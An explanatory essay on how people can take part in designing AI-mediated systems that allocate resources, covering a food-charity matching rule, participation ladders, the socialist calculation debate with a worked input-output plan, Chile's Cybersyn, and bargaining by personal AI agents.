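# Human participation in the design of AI systems that gather people's needs and allocate resources

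## What is an AI-mediated coordination system, and where can people take part in it?

A coordination system is a set of rules and software that takes in many people's claims and produces a joint decision or an allocation of resources. School districts use such systems to place pupils, and charities use them to share out donated food. In an AI-mediated system, software does part of the work that officials, markets or meetings would otherwise do. It may gather the claims, infer what people want from their behaviour, weigh one claim against another, or draft new rules. Some writers propose going much further, with AI planners that would allocate goods across whole economies, personal agents that would bargain for their owners, and assemblies in which a machine helps large groups to agree. Under any of these proposals, somebody still has to choose the system's goals, whose claims it accepts,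 how much weight each claim gets and when the rules change. Human participation in design means that the people who live under the system help make those choices.

In a hypothetical example, a charity in a mid-sized town collects surplus food from shops and delivers it to three pantries, which hand it out to households. A dispatcher used to choose the pantry for each load by telephone, but software now does this. This morning a supermarket offered a van-load of potatoes.

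### One load of potatoes, six stages

The load passes through six stages between the charity's first decision about its software and its next change to the rules. At each stage, either a person or a machine could decide.

| Stage | What a person could decide | What a machine could decide |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Setting the objective | Whether to aim for short drives, equal shares per hungry person, or help for the worst-off pantry | Which goal best fits the charity's past deliveries |
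| Deciding which claims count | Whether drivers' time matters, or people who visit no pantry | Which recorded facts best predict that a household is short of food |
| Collecting claims | What to ask the pantries, and whether to ask in person | Whom to text, and what to infer from stock records |
| Combining claims | How much poverty should weigh against distance | Each pantry's score, or even the weights |
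| Carrying out the result | Whether to accept the load or overrule the match | Which pantry to notify, and which to try next |
| Revising the rules | When to reopen the rules, and who has a vote | When to retune the weights from its own delivery log |

Real charities run software of this kind. Mertzanidis, Psomas and Verma (2024), in *Automating Food Drop*, describe a platform they built for a programme in Indiana that sends rejected truckloads of food to food banks instead of landfill. Their objective combined driver efficiency, which compares a driver's assigned trip with the shortest trip that passes through any food bank, and fairness, which compares how much food each food bank has received per person it serves. They proved that on some maps, no matching rule can guarantee every driver a trip of less than three times the shortest one and also guarantee a worthwhile level of fairness.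 A computer can calculate that trade-off, but Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019), in *WeBuildAI*, argue that optimisation alone cannot determine how much driving a fairer share is worth, because there is no fundamentally right balance.

The choice of which claims count is easy to miss because it is often made through a modelling assumption. The Food Drop model treats every food-insecure resident as a client of the nearest food bank and assumes that they all have the same tastes in food. This simplification is reasonable for routing trucks, but it means that nobody's preference for one food over another can affect a match. Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, thinks that the choice of whose views count cannot be left entirely to the machine, because any process for making it must start from somebody's views, and the designers have already picked whose. He compares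 this with the extension of the vote to women, which men had to vote for first.

Software does most of the collecting and combining today. A Food Drop driver fills in an online form with a location, a destination, a departure time, the weight and type of food, the reason it was rejected and a photograph. The food banks submit nothing in advance; the software already has their locations, the number of people they serve and what those people have received so far. It finds the food bank nearest the driver's starting point and the one nearest the destination, then picks whichever has received less per person. This rule uses no machine learning and can be stated in one sentence, so at least some algorithms are simple enough for the public to understand.

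The invented charity uses a slightly different rule. Its software rates each pantry from 0 to 1 on need and on closeness to the donor, then takes a weighted average. If *w* is the weight on need, the pantry's score is *w* × need + (1 − *w*) × closeness.

| Pantry | Need | Closeness | Score at *w* = 0.5 | Score at *w* = 0.6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mill Street | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.62 |
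| Hillside | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| St Anne's | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The potatoes go to Hillside when the weight *w* is 0.5 and to Mill Street when it is 0.6, with the switch at about 0.58. Whoever sets *w* has therefore decided this delivery, and many later ones, without examining any of them individually.

People can still use some judgement when a match is carried out. In Food Drop, a representative of the chosen food bank gets a text message with a link and can accept or reject the load. After a rejection, the software tries another food bank, and after the fifth rejection a human takes over. Revising the matching rule is slower and rarer. A machine could revise it continuously, for instance by adjusting the weights to reduce refusals, but the rule might then gradually come to favour pantries with paid staff who answer their texts, without anyone having decided that it should.

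### Need, demand and preference

People often describe such software as finding out "what people need", a phrase that covers three different things. The potatoes could go to a different place depending on which of the three the software uses.

Mill Street serves the poorest district in town. Its shelves are empty and some of its families will skip meals this week, but its two volunteers have been too busy to send a request. Hillside has wealthy supporters; it asked for the load within minutes and offered the most towards the cost of the van. St Anne's has enough food overall and no money to spare, but it runs a hot kitchen and ranks potatoes first on this week's list, which neither of the other pantries does. Allocating by need would send the load to Mill Street, by demand to Hillside, and by preference to St Anne's.

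Need here means what a person requires to avoid serious harm or to live decently, whether or not they ask or can pay for it. This is close to the account in *To Have a Need* (Colton, 2023), which holds that a person needs something when the expected quality of their life depends on it in a certain way. Demand is what a person asks for or would pay for, so it reflects income as well as wants. Preference is a person's ranking of outcomes, which they may state or others may infer from their behaviour. In social policy, *Taxonomy of social need* (Bradshaw, 1972) divides need into four kinds, which the encyclopedia article *Needs, Basic* summarises as normative (judged against a set standard), comparative (judged against other people's situation), felt and expressed. Mill Street has high normative and comparative need but no expressed need, so a system that collects only requests would not find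 it.

Feeding America, the non-profit that distributes donated food to regional food banks across the United States, ran into this problem. *How Food Banks Use Markets to Feed the Poor* (Prendergast, 2017) describes how, until 2005, it offered loads of food through a queue. A food bank's place depended on how much food it had received relative to its "Goal Factor", a measure of need based roughly on the number of poor people in its area. The queue measured need in pounds and took little account of what each food bank already had, so Idaho's was offered potatoes when it had a warehouse full of them. Selling the food for real money would have revealed what food banks wanted, but Feeding America feared that budgets would then depend on fund-raising skill and local wealth, which is the Hillside problem.

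The designers responded by inventing a currency. Each food bank receives "shares" in proportion to its Goal Factor and bids them in auctions for truckloads of food. A food bank's need therefore determines how many shares it gets, and it decides which food to spend them on. The bids resemble ordinary market demand, but with most of the influence of wealth removed. Someone had to think of this design and argue for it, and records of past deliveries would not have settled whether to adopt it.

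### Design participation, input participation and oversight

People can take part in an AI-mediated coordination system through input, design or oversight, and a system can offer a lot of one and none of another. Input participation means supplying claims, votes or data to a system whose rules others have chosen. Design participation means helping to choose or change the objective, the admissible claims, the weights or the aggregation rule (the procedure that turns many claims into one result). Oversight is the power to inspect, challenge, correct or stop the system's decisions.

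The school choice system that San Francisco's school district introduced in 2011 took families' input without giving them a part in its design. Families could rank as many of the district's 72 elementary schools as they liked, and an algorithm matched children to places. *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?* (Robertson and Salehi, 2020) distinguishes between preferences over a system's output and preferences over its parameters, such as whether having a sibling at the school should count for more than living nearby. Families could express only the first kind on the ranking form. They also could not use a ranking of existing schools to express the demand of the district's African American Parent Advisory Council for good programmes in poorly resourced neighbourhoods, so that children would not have to leave them.

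People can also take part in design without giving any input. The three pantries might settle the scoring rule at an annual meeting and then submit nothing for the rest of the year, while the software works from census figures and delivery records. Oversight can also exist without either design participation or input. A residents' board might have the power to read the logs, reverse a delivery and switch the software off, even though it had no hand in writing the rule and has no way to submit its own claims. This oversight is valuable, but it works one decision at a time. If the board sends today's potatoes to Mill Street, the same rule still decides where tomorrow's carrots go.

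It also matters who holds each kind of power. Food bank directors had all three kinds at Feeding America. Eight of them sat on the group that redesigned the system, the food banks bid in it every day, and a committee of three directors hears appeals from food banks that think the formula leaves out something relevant. Prendergast lists no seat on the redesign group for the people who eat the food. Lee and colleagues had a food charity's staff, donors, volunteers and recipient organisations help write its matching rule, but they also left out those organisations' clients. Boulder Food Rescue's *BFR Participation Framework* (2019) is unusually careful on this point for a charity's document. It calls everyone who uses its programmes "participants", and distinguishes them from clients who also give feedback, volunteer, or make decisions about a programme. A client can give feedback and volunteer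 for years without making any of those decisions.

### From being told to deciding

The best-known scale of participation, from Arnstein's (1969) *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*, predates all of this software. Arnstein had advised the US federal housing department on citizen participation, and she drew her examples from American anti-poverty and urban renewal programmes. Her ladder has eight rungs. On the bottom two, manipulation and therapy, officials manage people while claiming to involve them. The next three are informing, consultation and placation, which she called tokenism because people can hear and speak, and at placation may advise from a seat on a committee, but officials keep the right to decide. Citizens first gain a share of power at partnership, where they and officials negotiate ground rules that neither can change alone. At delegated power, citizens have the dominant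 say over a programme, and at citizen control they run it.

Arnstein's account of consultation is relevant to any system that learns from what people ask for. In survey after survey, poor mothers said they most wanted small playgrounds for their young children. But most of the women had answered without knowing what else was possible, and Arnstein suspected that they would have ranked playgrounds lower had they known that free prepaid health insurance might be an option. More surveys or better statistics would not have told the women what their options were.

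She acknowledged that the ladder treats the powerful and the powerless as single blocs when neither is one, and that real programmes might need 150 rungs. She also noted that it leaves out the obstacles to climbing it, including officials' racism and paternalism, and poor communities' lack of organisation and technical knowledge.

*The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Madaio and colleagues, 2023) adapts the idea to AI with four modes of participation, which are consult, include, collaborate and own. In the food charity, staff would consult the pantries by asking them to rank some weights, include them by having them debate rules that staff had drafted, and collaborate by drafting candidate rules with them. Pantries would own the process if they also decided how rules get made. For each mode, Delgado and colleagues ask why participation is needed, what is open to discussion, who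 is involved, and what form it takes. The resulting grid shows when a project gives people great freedom over a trivial matter. They do not claim that every project should end in ownership. That seems right, since few pantry managers want to work on routing code in their spare time.

Neither scale covers much about who can start the process, though this may be the most important power over software that runs for years. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024) includes this power in its levels, which run from L0, where one authority decides everything, to L5. At L1, a public process informs the authority. At L2, it produces a finished decision that takes effect unless the authority amends or vetoes it by a procedure fixed beforehand. At L3, the decision binds. L4 adds an automatic trigger. For example, the charity might commit itself to a binding vote whenever one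 pantry's share falls below a set level. At L5, the participants also control the triggers and procedures, through a system of checks and balances. L3 and L5 differ mostly in the sixth stage, revising the rules.

### Effective or only formal

A high place on one of these scales can still give people little influence. Arnstein distinguished the "empty ritual" of participation from the power to affect the outcome, and gave an example from Providence, Rhode Island. Elected residents of a half-black, half-white neighbourhood spent an hour discussing where to put six playgrounds. Several black representatives objected that four would go in the white district. A city official replied with a long technical explanation of costs per square foot. Most of the residents plainly did not follow it, but they endorsed his plan. Federal observers could see that the budget allowed fairer options.

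The same thing can happen without jargon or bad faith. Suppose the food charity holds a binding vote on *w*, and the ballot offers 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. Hillside gets the potatoes under all three, so the vote is formal design participation but has no effect for this load. St Anne's would gain nothing even if the ballot offered every possible weight, because it always scores 0.5 and one of the others always beats it. Its only chance is to persuade the others, two stages earlier, to admit preference as a claim.

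Design participation is effective when a different decision by the participants would have led to a different rule, and so to different allocations, and when they understood enough to know which decision they wanted. It is only formal when they have the right to decide but either condition fails. Each stage handed to a machine makes these conditions somewhat harder to meet. If software drafts the options, the ballot may be too narrow, and if it also infers the claims and tunes the weights, people may no longer be able to tell what their vote would change. The question is whether people can keep design participation as machines take over more of the six stages and, if so, whether it will be effective or only formal.

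## Could an AI planner gather needs and allocate goods without markets?

In the most ambitious coordination system proposed so far, a public agency would plan a whole economy with few markets or none. It would use software to collect information about everyone's needs, decide what to produce and distribute the results. Economists have argued about whether this could work since 1920, in the socialist calculation debate. For a long time, much of the argument was about whether anyone could do the necessary calculations. Computers have largely solved that problem, but a planner still has to get its data from somewhere, and the people who would live under the plan may or may not have a say in that data.

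### From Neurath to Hayek

After the First World War, the Viennese philosopher and economist Otto Neurath argued for planning in kind, in which a planner would count tonnes of coal, hours of work and homes without converting them into money. In his lecture slides *The Evidence-based Policy Path to Socialism*, the economist Suresh Naidu reduces the idea to an agency that directly chooses where labour and other inputs go.

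Ludwig von Mises replied in 1920 that even a well-meaning planner with a finished list of goods to produce would not know how best to make them. Dapprich and Greenwood explain his argument in *Cybersocialism and the Future of the Socialist Calculation Debate* (2024). Builders can put up a house in brick or timber, with many labourers or a few machines. To compare these methods, a planner has to know what else people could have done with the bricks and machines, and no physical unit captures that. Some socialists wanted to count everything in hours of labour, but this leaves out the scarcity of land and minerals. Market prices express all of these factors in one unit, and Mises believed that only real trade in materials and equipment could produce such prices. His followers, known as the Austrian school, still hold this view. In Truitt and Busk's *The Calculation Debate in a New Century* (2026),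 a conversation between an Austrian economist and a socialist philosopher, the requirement is that a decision-maker can estimate beforehand whether a project will be worth its cost and check afterwards whether it was, which is possible only if owners can sell their capital.

The Polish economist Oskar Lange argued in 1936 that a planning board could set prices itself. Firms would treat the board's prices as given, and the board would raise the price of whatever ran short and lower the price of whatever piled up. Enrico Barone had already shown in 1908 that if a planner knows every production method and the supply of every input, the solution to a set of equations gives an efficient plan and its prices. Lange's board would find those prices by trial and error. He kept ordinary markets for jobs and consumer goods, so shoppers would still show what they wanted by spending.

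Friedrich Hayek objected that nobody knows these things in the way the equations require, which is now called the knowledge problem. In a 1945 essay that Gmeiner (2020) quotes, he described economic knowledge as "dispersed bits of incomplete and frequently contradictory knowledge" held by separate people. For example, a shipper decides on the spot how to move a cargo, and a trader makes a living from price differences between two places. Some of what they know is tacit, so they could not write it down for a planner. They also keep learning by responding to prices, so a planner that abolished the market would lose the activity that produces the information, however good its questionnaires were. Feeding America had a mild version of this problem until auctions replaced its queue.

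### A plan for two goods

Many planning proposals start from an input-output table, which lists how much of each good it takes to make every other good. Suppose an island makes only food and fuel.

| Used up in production | Making 1 unit of food | Making 1 unit of fuel |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Food | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Fuel | 0.3 | 0.4 |

These four numbers form the input table A = [[0.2, 0.1], [0.3, 0.4]]. For every unit of food they grow, farmers use 0.2 units of food, as seed and fodder, and 0.3 units of fuel. The fuel plant distils some crops, so each unit of fuel takes 0.1 units of food and 0.4 units of fuel. The planner wants the islanders to end up with 45 units of food and 90 of fuel each week, or d = (45, 90). Economists call d "final demand", though it could just as well be a list of needs. The unknown is x, the total output of each good, which has to cover both what the islanders consume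 and what production uses up:

x = Ax + d

Rearranging gives (I − A)x = d. Here I is the identity matrix, with ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, which leaves x unchanged when it multiplies it. The solution is

x = (I − A)^−1 d = (80, 190)

where the exponent −1 marks the inverse, the matrix that undoes multiplication by (I − A). The answer is easy to check. Of the 80 units of food, farms use 16 and the fuel plant uses 19, which leaves 45. Of the 190 units of fuel, farms use 24 and the plant uses 76, which leaves 90. The planner could also get there in rounds. Making (45, 90) uses up (18, 49.5), making that uses up (8.55, 25.2), and so on, and all the rounds together add up to (80, 190).

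The table for a real economy is much bigger, but the method is the same. Samothrakis (2020), in *Open Loop In Natura Economic Planning*, found it trivial to plan for up to 50,000 industrial goods and 5,000 final goods on ordinary hardware.

Suppose that the island has 1,800 hours of labour a week, and that a unit of food takes 13 hours and a unit of fuel takes 4, on top of the inputs in the table. The plan uses 80 × 13 + 190 × 4 = 1,800 hours. Then a nurse reports that children in the poorest villages are not eating enough, and she proposes d = (63, 54) instead. The same formula gives x = (96, 138), which takes 96 × 13 + 138 × 4 = 1,800 hours. Both plans are feasible and use all the available labour. Every extra unit of food means giving up two units of fuel, but the arithmetic cannot determine whether feeding the children better justifies colder houses.

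The first version of d might have come from what households bought last year, and the second from a survey of need. A planner could also ask every islander for their own d and merge the answers, but someone has to choose the rule for merging, and voting theorists have proved that no such rule has every property people would want. The table A also involves choices. The 13 hours assume a certain pace of work, and the table has no row for the smoke from the fuel plant.

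### Which objections survive better computers?

The economist Paul Cockshott projected in 2019 that a supercomputer could draw up a five-year plan for 200 million products in 22 minutes. Dapprich and Greenwood, who report this figure, add that researchers had so far calculated plans only for small test economies. Dapprich's own model sets totals for whole sectors, and planning for individual factories would take far more computing. But hardware and algorithms keep improving, so objections based on running time get weaker every year. A planner that can recalculate overnight can also respond to a drought faster than Lange's board would have. The entrepreneurs in a market can consider only a finite number of possible products, so the related objection that a planner would have to consider infinitely many applies to markets too.

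The objections about knowledge have held up better. Peter Boettke and Rosolino Candela, two present-day economists of the Austrian school, think of the market as a process of social learning. Conversable Economist's *Will AI Make a Planned Economy Feasible* (2023) reports their view that a model that assumes away change also assumes away growth. They ask how a planner would tell which of the possible production methods are worth using.

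Dapprich has a decent answer to that. His method starts from a long menu of possible techniques and finds the combination that best meets the targets. It also yields a shadow price for each scarce input, which is how much the best achievable result would improve if the planner had one more unit of that input. Managers could use these prices much as firms use market prices, to judge whether the inputs a new process saves are worth more than the inputs it uses. But shadow prices depend on the objective, so whoever writes the objective also sets the prices that every manager sees. If the islanders decide that food for hungry children should count double, for example, the shadow price of an hour of work on the island changes.

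It is harder to say who would invent the techniques on the menu. Martinelli (2024), in *An Agent Based Approach to the Limits of Economic Planning*, thinks that Mises and Hayek never explained clearly enough why AI could not plan an economy, and suggests that a planned economy lacks entrepreneurs. Dapprich and Greenwood see no reason why engineers could not work on products the planners had not considered. But they concede that cybersocialists, their term for people who want to plan by computer, have not worked out what would motivate people to innovate.

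*The Algorithmic Calculation Problem*, a 2026 preprint, extends the objection to foundation models, the large models trained on broad data that underlie today's chatbots. It argues that these models compress patterns from data that markets generated, and that a planned economy would stop producing a crucial part of that data, the competing bids that show what people are willing to give up for each thing. This seems right, because a better model does not supply bids that nobody has made. The preprint also claims more broadly that such models cannot produce the forward-looking knowledge that entrepreneurs do. That is less convincing, since a planner's AI could run trials and learn from them. The preprint's data do not settle the matter. They cover 127 AI firms and show, among other things, that dependence on a model provider helps predict whether a firm survives.

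Even some sceptics see a role for participation. Knowledge Problem's *AI and Economic Calculation* argues that machines cannot discover opportunity costs unless people put their preferences into the algorithm. If so, a planner that excluded people would be worse at meeting its own goals.

Better computers also do little to make people report honestly. Suppose the managers of the fuel plant want some slack, and claim that each unit of fuel takes 0.5 units of fuel to make when it takes 0.4. The formula now gives an output of about (85, 231), which would need about 2,030 hours of work. The planner would conclude that the island lacks the labor for (45, 90) and would cut somebody's share. Sensors might catch this particular lie, but they can't measure how much a plant could produce with more effort. Households face a similar temptation if the planner hands out food by reported need. Samothrakis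 assumes that everyone has an interest in cooperating. Cockshott and his co-author Allin Cottrell were more careful in 1993, in a passage that P2P Foundation's *Problem with Technosocialism* quotes. They wrote that a planned economy needs incentives for people to supply accurate information, as well as the right hardware and software.

Letting workers draw up the plan does not remove the problem. From the mid-1970s, Yugoslav workers had the power to plan their activities from the ground up. In *Learning (Non-)Planning from Yugoslav Socialism*, Freyberg-Inan and Platenkamp (2026) conclude from this failed experiment that material incentives do not work when responsibilities are tangled together. They find the same flaw in four current models of democratic planning, including Cockshott and Cottrell's. On the island, for example, if the farmers, the fuel plant and the villages all approve a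 plan and the fuel runs out, it has to be clear who bears the loss.

### Cybersyn

Chile tried part of this idea in the early 1970s. By the end of 1971, Salvador Allende's socialist government had taken over more than 150 enterprises, including 12 of the country's 20 largest companies, but it had little experience of running them. Fernando Flores, a young engineer in the government, brought in Stafford Beer, a British consultant who applied cybernetics, the study of how systems regulate themselves, to management. Their project was called Cybersyn. According to Jacobin's *The Cybersyn Revolution* (2015), each factory was to send ten to twelve production figures a day over a network of telex machines, a kind of remote typewriter. One mainframe computer would check the figures for anything unusual. The factory would be told about a problem first and given a set time to fix it before the government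 could step in.

In 1972, Beer proposed that workers, rather than engineers, should build one part of the system, the models of their factories, because workers understood the shop floor best. Instead, the historian Eden Medina writes in an article that NSI Delhi (2013) reposted, engineers and scientists visited the plants, picked about five variables for each and decided how long a factory would have to fix a problem. They had explicit instructions to work with committees of workers, but they often talked down to the workers or dealt only with the managers. Most workers never knew that the system existed.

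| Decision | The plan for Cybersyn | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Which figures to track | Workers help to model their own factory | Engineers chose, often with managers only |
| How long a factory has to fix a problem | Engineers set a period for each firm | Engineers set it, but operators alerted officials at once |
| How much to produce | A manager appointed by the government decides | Workers gained no say through Cybersyn |
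| How to use the data | Workers get simple versions of the control room, with blackboards | The 1973 coup came before the training programmes took effect |

The quick alerts bypassed the waiting period, which was the main protection for the factories' independence. Drawing on Medina's later book, the statistician Cosma Shalizi writes in his notes *Project Cybersyn* (2022) that when the staff noticed a problem, they told the factory, the state agency's telex room and the project's director at the same time. The design included this protection, but the staff could drop it in their daily work, and workers who did not know about the system could not object.

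Beer also wanted to put meters in a sample of homes, so people could show the government or the television studio how much they liked a political speech while they watched it. They would have given a great deal of input this way, but they would have had no part in designing the system.

Cybersyn proved most useful during a strike in October 1972, when the government used the telex network to coordinate about 200 loyal trucks against 40,000 striking drivers. The forecasting software and the control room seem to have played no part. The strike ended with a political deal that brought military officers into the cabinet, and the coup of September 1973 ended the project. Shalizi concludes that even a finished Cybersyn would have been a dashboard of performance figures with alerts, not a planning system. Cybersyn is therefore weak evidence on whether a planner could replace markets. It is better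 evidence about participation, because workers were mostly not involved even though the government wanted them to be and the engineers had orders to involve them.

Jacobin raises a further worry about Beer's idea. If workers put their knowledge into software, a later government could use it against them. The worry was plausible. Medina's article records that members of Chile's opposition wrote to congratulate Beer on everything except the worker participation, and that the repressive governments of Brazil and South Africa invited him to build similar systems.

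### Who would set the objective now?

Current proposals differ more in how they get d than in how they calculate x. Samothrakis would plan only for necessities and leave the rest of the economy to the market. He accepts that a planner may not know what to produce when tastes vary widely and change constantly, but he thinks this matters much less for food, shelter and electricity, where most people's priorities are similar. This is a good argument for starting with necessities. Each day citizens would report what they want, and each night software would update the plan. He measures success by the plan's "humanity", which is roughly the smallest share of any promised good that any group of citizens receives. If everyone gets all their promised food but pensioners get only 60 per cent of their promised heating, the plan scores 0.6.

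Dapprich and Greenwood discuss a planner that would also handle ordinary consumer goods. Citizens would buy these with tokens that, unlike money, do not circulate. The planner would raise a good's token price when it ran short and lower it when it piled up. It would then make more of the goods whose price was high relative to their cost of production. On the island, food takes twice as much labour as fuel, counting the labour in the inputs. If shoppers bid the price of food up to three times the price of fuel, the planner would move workers to the farms. This addresses much of Hayek's problem on the consumer's side, and machine-learning forecasts might improve it. But the planner responds to demand expressed in tokens, so a hungry child without tokens has no effect on the plan. Whoever decides how many tokens each person gets therefore has a large influence on d.

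O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, want to allocate goods by need instead. They belong to the post-growth school, which rejects rising GDP as a goal for wealthy countries. They point out that markets respond to people's ability to pay, and that people do not always want or even recognise what would improve their lives. They suggest that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do almost any intellectual task a person can, might understand needs better than today's institutions do. Societies could then meet those needs through universal public services. The AI would draft a range of policy options, and people would debate them and decide by direct democracy.

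They would also replace maximising with "satisficing", which means meeting several minimum standards at once within resource limits. If the island's minimum were 60 units of food and 50 of fuel, the first plan would fail and the nurse's would pass. O'Neill and colleagues want communities to decide together what is enough. On paper, this gives people more of a say in design than the other planning schemes do. The proposal is only a sketch, though, and its claim that AGI may remove the old obstacle to planning is about computational complexity, which was already the weakest objection. If the AI drafts all the options, the islanders run the same risk as the food charity's pantries did with their narrow ballot.

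Other socialists would rather keep markets. Sunkara, Beggs and Burgis (2025), in *The Plans That Failed*, blame the collapse of Soviet planning on chronic shortages, bad incentives and political rigidity, and they want to combine democratic control and social ownership with markets. Busk (2026), in *The Specter of Planning*, describes a version in which workers own their firms and run them by vote, and the firms still compete for customers. His essay introduces *Economic Planning* (2026), a special issue of the journal *Emancipations* published in July, which also contains the paper on Yugoslavia and the conversation with the Austrian economist. In the same issue, Tremblay-Pepin (2026), in *From Models to Modules*, welcomes a partial shift from models of entire economies towards separate modules. This fits Samothrakis's more modest aim, and a module for food or heating would also be easier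 for its users to understand and change.

| Proposal | Who sets the objective | How people could change it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Daily planning of necessities (Samothrakis) | The designer defines success; citizens report quantities | No procedure; he sets the democratic question aside |
| Token economy (Dapprich and Greenwood) | Shoppers steer the mix of consumer goods; politics would settle incomes and public goods | By buying differently; the political process is left open |
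| Allocation by need (O'Neill and colleagues) | The public chooses among options that an AI has drafted | By deliberation and direct vote; no stated way to reject all the options |
| Worker-owned firms in markets (Busk) | Each firm's workers, under pressure from customers | By a vote in the firm; there is no single objective for the economy |

### Naidu's experiments

The table supports Naidu's complaint that democratic socialists interested in planning have concentrated on complexity and economic design, and have done much less work on the political design that would "inform, constrain, and calibrate" the planner's algorithm. He also thinks that modern social democracies already use taxes, public services and regulated prices to deliver what early planners wanted, so he sees little reason to revive the old planning board. He would instead add more experimentation and democracy.

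One of Naidu's examples is New York's minimum wage for food delivery workers. The city subpoenaed the app companies' data and used it to estimate what wage was feasible. The companies then changed when workers could log on. He imagines a wage that would rise with demand for deliveries, but a regulator could not infer demand from the records alone, because the number of orders already depends on the price. It would have to keep trying different prices to learn how demand responds.

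This is a partial answer to Hayek, since experiments create knowledge that no one had before. Naidu regards entrepreneurship as capitalism's way of experimenting, but he considers it wasteful because firms keep the results private and do not scale their bets to how much they need to learn. He also worries that if governments relied on models trained on records of people's lives without trying anything new, people could end up trapped in past patterns. Such models already exist for Denmark and predict various life outcomes.

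Policy experiments are usually run on poor people or offenders for the benefit of officials. Naidu proposes instead that the people in an experiment see the results, argue about them and use them to decide what to do next. He warns that experiments on this scale interfere with people's lives and would be extremely oppressive without democratic legitimacy. People would have to be willing to be in the control group.

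On the island, half of the villages could live under the first plan for a winter and half under the nurse's, and the villagers could then compare the results. This would help with the problem Arnstein saw in the playground surveys, because the villagers could learn about an alternative before they chose. But somebody would still have to decide which two plans to try and whether to judge them by the children's weight or by the temperature indoors. Naidu does not say who would decide this, or how the villagers could stop a trial early. Parents under the first plan might want to stop it well before spring.

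## Could personal AI agents bargain for people instead?

A planner needs somebody to write its list of goods. Some writers would avoid the list by giving each person a personal agent, an AI system that searches, negotiates or transacts for its owner. Millions of these agents would settle conflicts over noise, traffic and land by making deals. Each agent would act on what its owner knows and wants, which offers an answer to Hayek's knowledge problem. But agents can only bargain under rules about who owns what, who may refuse a deal and how bids turn into a price. Somebody has to make those rules, even though people seem to be in charge because they instruct their own agents.

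### Coase and the cost of making a deal

The economist Ronald Coase argued that people whose activities conflict could often strike a private bargain. Suppose a bar earns an extra £20 a night by playing loud music after eleven, and a quiet night is worth £30 to the family next door. If the family has a right to quiet, the bar will not offer enough to buy it. If the bar has a right to play, the family can pay it £25 to stop, and both sides come out £5 ahead. The night is quiet in both cases, and the law affects only whether the family has to pay for it.

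This works only if bargaining costs less than there is to gain. If it costs £15 a night to find the right person, agree on terms and check that the bar keeps its word, and there is only £10 to gain, nobody makes the deal, and the music continues if the bar has the right to play it. Economists call these transaction costs. They grow quickly with the number of people involved, which is one reason a town bans lorries at certain hours instead of asking 4,000 households what they would charge to let one past.

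Krier, who leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but wrote *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* in a personal capacity, argues that AI agents could cut these costs to almost nothing. In one of his examples, a family has a child with asthma, so its agent asks a high price for letting diesel fumes into the street. A delivery lorry's agent compares the residents' fees with the cost of a detour and picks the cheaper option. If a neighbour in labour needs to get to hospital, everyone's agents drop their price to zero, or even pay to clear the road. Krier once lived in a part of London that closed its streets to through traffic at certain times, which annoyed taxi drivers and shopkeepers. He suggests that with agents, taxis could pay to cut through, and noise limits and parking rules would adjust within seconds as new bids arrived, without waiting years for a council vote.

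Having personal AI agents bargain for people is an attractive idea for small, reversible nuisances, but somebody still has to decide which claims count. Suppose 40 households each ask 5p to let a lorry past, and a detour would cost the haulier £1.50. The fees come to £2, so the lorry takes the detour. If the rules let only the 25 households nearest the road charge a fee, the total is £1.25 and the lorry drives through. Somebody also has to decide whether households along the detour can charge.

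Krier also wants the state to enforce contracts and to ban outright anything that nobody could sensibly price, such as work on a pathogen that could cause a pandemic.

### The bargaining club

In Krier's higher-stakes example, a developer wants to put up an ugly building in a residential neighbourhood. The developer's agent would have to find a price that every homeowner accepts. If the residents value the look of the neighbourhood more than the developer values the site, the price will be too high and the developer will give up. But any homeowner can block the project, so each has a reason to demand a very high price.

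Krier's remedy is a voluntary bargaining club. Each owner privately enters the lowest payment they would accept, and software turns the entries into one take-it-or-leave-it offer. Krier says owners do best by entering their true minimum, because an inflated entry may prevent a deal and, since everyone receives the same clearing price, would not increase anyone's payment. This claim depends on how the software calculates the price from the entries, which he does not specify.

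Suppose three owners have true minimums of £10,000, £20,000 and £60,000. If all three must agree and all receive the same amount, the obvious price is the highest reported minimum. If they report honestly, that is £60,000 each, or £180,000 in total. If the third owner reports £75,000 instead, the price rises to £75,000 each, and that owner gains £15,000 if the developer would pay at least £225,000. If the developer would not pay that much, the deal fails, but the third owner loses nothing, because £60,000 would only just have made up for the building. The other two owners do face the risk that Krier describes. The first would come out £50,000 ahead in an honest deal and could lose all of it by asking for too much.

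The club could instead take its price from an outside source, such as a valuer who sets it at 50 each. The owners can then safely be honest, because nothing they enter can change the price. But the third owner turns down 50 and the deal fails, even though the developer's 150 is well above the 90 the owners need in total.

Other payment rules run into trouble too. Here the developer would pay up to 150.

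| What each owner receives | Is honesty safe? | Result if all three are honest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The highest reported minimum | No, the third owner gains by padding | Fails, because it would cost 180 |
| 50, fixed from outside | Yes | Fails, because the third owner refuses |
| Their own reported minimum | No, all three gain by padding | Succeeds at a cost of 90 |
| 150 minus the other two owners' reported minimums | Yes | Succeeds, but costs 270 |

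Under the last rule, an owner's entry can affect whether the deal happens but never how much that owner receives, so nobody gains by lying. The payments are 70, 80 and 120, and somebody other than the developer would have to cover the shortfall of 120.

The economists George Mailath and Andrew Postlewaite proved in 1990 that this problem gets worse as the group grows, provided that each member's minimum is private, anyone can refuse, and no outside money comes in. Suppose the developer could comfortably cover everyone's true minimum, but could not afford to pay every owner as much as the most reluctant owner might want. As the number of owners rises, the chance of a deal falls towards zero under every possible rule, even if everyone knows that a deal could leave them all better off. One owner's stated minimum among thousands almost never decides the outcome, so each owner can overstate it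 at very little risk. The only way to remove the temptation is to pay everybody nearly as much as the most reluctant owner might want. Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, cite a related result that no decentralised bargaining mechanism can guarantee both efficiency and honesty when people have private information.

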